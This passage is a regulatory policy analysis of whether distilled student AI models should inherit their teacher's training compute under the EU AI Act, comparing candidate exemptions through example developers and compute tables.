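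A student that counted as the same model as its teacher would not be exempt, because the provider would have to include it in its continuing assessment of the teacher. Versions that are widely used or have few safeguards get particular attention under the code. The student trained from scratch currently has no systemic-risk duties, because it is a separate model with a total of only 8.2×10^23 FLOP.

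The code has a closer match, which it calls a "similarly safe or safer model". A company can compare a new model with a reference model that has completed a full assessment and whose risks were acceptable. The new model qualifies, separately for each risk, if:

1. the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm
2. it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't add materially to the risk
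3. no known difference, including in safeguards, would materially increase the risk

The company can then skip evaluations by independent outsiders and need not give them free access after release. It must still assess the model itself and report to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. A talk on *The EU Code of Practice* uses Anthropic's models as an example. In it, a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

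Only the third condition deals directly with the loss of safeguards, and it covers only known differences. A company that never tested its student's refusals might not know of any. An exemption for students should require testing refusals, which is much cheaper than a full assessment.

### Limiting duties to what changed

The AI Act's Recital 109 takes a similar approach when one company modifies another's model. The new provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added.

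This limit applies only to the basic duties. If a company changes a systemic-risk model enough to become its provider, the European Commission expects the company to notify the AI Office and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

A change to a model usually counts as large if it meets the one-third rule described earlier. If the law treated distillation as a modification of the teacher, almost no small student would reach that limit. Training the example student and generating its training data takes 1.7% of the compute used to train its teacher. To reach a third, the developer would have to use 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold even without counting the teacher's training compute.

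Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower limit for fine-tuning. They would count it toward a model's total only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, roughly the extra training needed for a measurable improvement. The example student would also be far below this limit.

Both limits are about capabilities, and we can infer little about safeguards from them. Budathoki and colleagues more than tripled the success rate of attacks on one model using four consumer graphics cards. A better rule would list what to retest, such as the student's refusals and how easily someone could remove them, and let the developer rely on the teacher's results for the rest.

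### Arguing that the student is weak

Article 52(2) of the AI Act already lets a provider ask to be released from the systemic-risk duties. When a provider notifies the Commission that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it can present evidence that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. It does this mainly by using benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model can't match the most advanced models, and promising good safeguards is not enough.

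Developers of most small students should be able to win this argument, since the threshold rises as the best models improve. The argument also depends on what the student can do, regardless of who made its teacher, so it is better targeted than any exemption based on the teacher's status.

But full inheritance would make the procedure harder to use. The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and the example student's total would be nearly five times the threshold, almost entirely because of its teacher. The provider also has to comply while it waits for an answer. If hundreds of small developers applied, the Commission would need a much faster process, such as automatically accepting students that score below a published level. The code's drafters have already asked for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

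### Cheap students and open-weight teachers

A minimum cost, like the $5 million in New York's repealed clause, would exempt hobbyists whether or not anyone had assessed the teacher. It would also exempt developers who weaken a model's safeguards, because weakening them takes so little training.

Casper and colleagues propose excluding open-weight teachers. This exclusion has a different justification, which is that anyone can already use the teacher. By the same logic, the EU's code does not require a company to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is already free to download.

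Casper and colleagues suggest a six-month exception for a developer's own releases. If a company published its 4.8×10^25 FLOP teacher in January, the teacher's compute would count toward a student it started work on in May, but not one it started in August. Their definition of a developer includes its formal partners, so two partners couldn't avoid counting that compute by having one publish the teacher and the other train the student.

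The exclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone has assessed the teacher. It works best for students that add little to what the teacher can already do. Casper and colleagues mention a second, lower threshold, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, for the training that developers add to a very capable open model. They leave the details to regulators.

### Four students

Suppose four developers each make the 3-billion-parameter student from the first section, with a 4.8×10^25 FLOP teacher.

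- A company sells both the teacher and the student in the EU.
- A start-up trains the student on answers it buys from the teacher's developer.
- The teacher's developer publishes the student's weights but keeps the teacher closed.
- The student's teacher has never had an assessment, because its developer uses it only in-house or offers it only outside the EU.

The table shows what each exemption would do if full inheritance were law in the EU.

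| Exemption | Company's own student | Start-up's student | Open-weight student | Student of an unreleased or foreign teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer, regulated teacher | Exempt | Full duties | Exempt | Full duties |
| Any regulated teacher | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties |
| Duties limited to changes | Retest safeguards | Retest safeguards, if it can rely on the teacher's results | Retest safeguards and their removal | Full duties |
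| $5 million minimum cost | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Open-weight teachers excluded | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties, unless the foreign teacher is open-weight |

A student made by the same company as its teacher has the best claim to an exemption, because the company has the teacher's test results, knows how it made the student and can compare the two directly. Even so, the company should have to check the student's safeguards.

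The start-up has a weaker claim because it can't see most of that evidence. Under the code, it could use the teacher as a reference model only if it had all the information needed for a full assessment, including the teacher's weights. The AI Office could help by confirming that the teacher's assessment is complete and stating which results apply to smaller students. Otherwise the start-up would have to repeat the tests or rely on a report it hasn't read.

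Publishing the student's weights changes the risk even if the student is identical to the company's own. The teacher's developer can monitor requests, filter answers and block abusive users, but it can do none of this once the student runs on other people's computers, and those people can also train away its refusals. A regulator would learn little about the open-weight student from an assessment that relied on those controls, so a blanket exemption is hardest to defend here. If the student's abilities are too limited to cause serious harm, Article 52(2) is a better basis for seeking relief.

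A student whose teacher was never released may have no earlier assessment to rely on. EU law may already cover some unreleased teachers, because the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service. A regulator could argue that making the student is such a process, but the Commission hasn't addressed this.

Foreign teachers are harder for the EU to regulate. If someone builds a foreign model into a product sold in the EU, the Commission holds the model's developer responsible, or the maker of the product if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. But a student trained only on a teacher's outputs doesn't contain the teacher, so these rules probably don't cover the teacher. An assessment of the teacher abroad might support exempting the student, but only if it was as thorough as the EU's.

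### What a blanket exemption would leave

A student should be exempt on the basis of its teacher's regulation only if the teacher has completed an assessment. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, so a teacher such as GPT-4o could be subject to the law without having completed one.

The exemption should require every teacher above the threshold to be regulated. Otherwise a company could train a student almost entirely on text from an unreleased teacher, add a single page from a regulated one, and claim the exemption. A student should never qualify if its own training compute and the compute used to generate its training data together exceed 10^25 FLOP, because the law covers it even without counting the teacher's training compute.

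Even with these conditions, the exemption would have a strange effect. Each student in the next table has 3 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens from a 400-billion-parameter teacher.

| Teacher's training compute (FLOP) | Teacher's status | Student's total (FLOP) | Student's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8×10^25 | Regulated and assessed | 4.9×10^25 | Exempt |
| 4.8×10^25 | Never regulated | 4.9×10^25 | Systemic-risk model |
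| 9.6×10^24 | Below the threshold | 1.04×10^25 | Systemic-risk model |

The student in the last row would have systemic-risk duties because its teacher was too small to be regulated. The first student, whose teacher used five times as much compute, would have none. A start-up could avoid the duties by switching to a larger teacher.

The same thing would happen to real models. Of the small models in the previous section, phi-4 would be exempt once GPT-4o had a completed assessment. Llama 4 Scout would not be exempt if Meta never placed its teacher, Behemoth, on the EU market. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 would not be exempt either, because its 32-billion-parameter teacher is below the threshold, and the student exceeds 10^25 FLOP only when the compute of both models is added together.

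With this exemption, full inheritance would still cover two groups of students. The first is students whose own compute and teacher's compute are each below the threshold but together cross it. For the example student, this happens only if the teacher is just below 10^25 FLOP. The second is students of large teachers that no regulator has assessed, and the compute of those teachers is often the hardest to find out.
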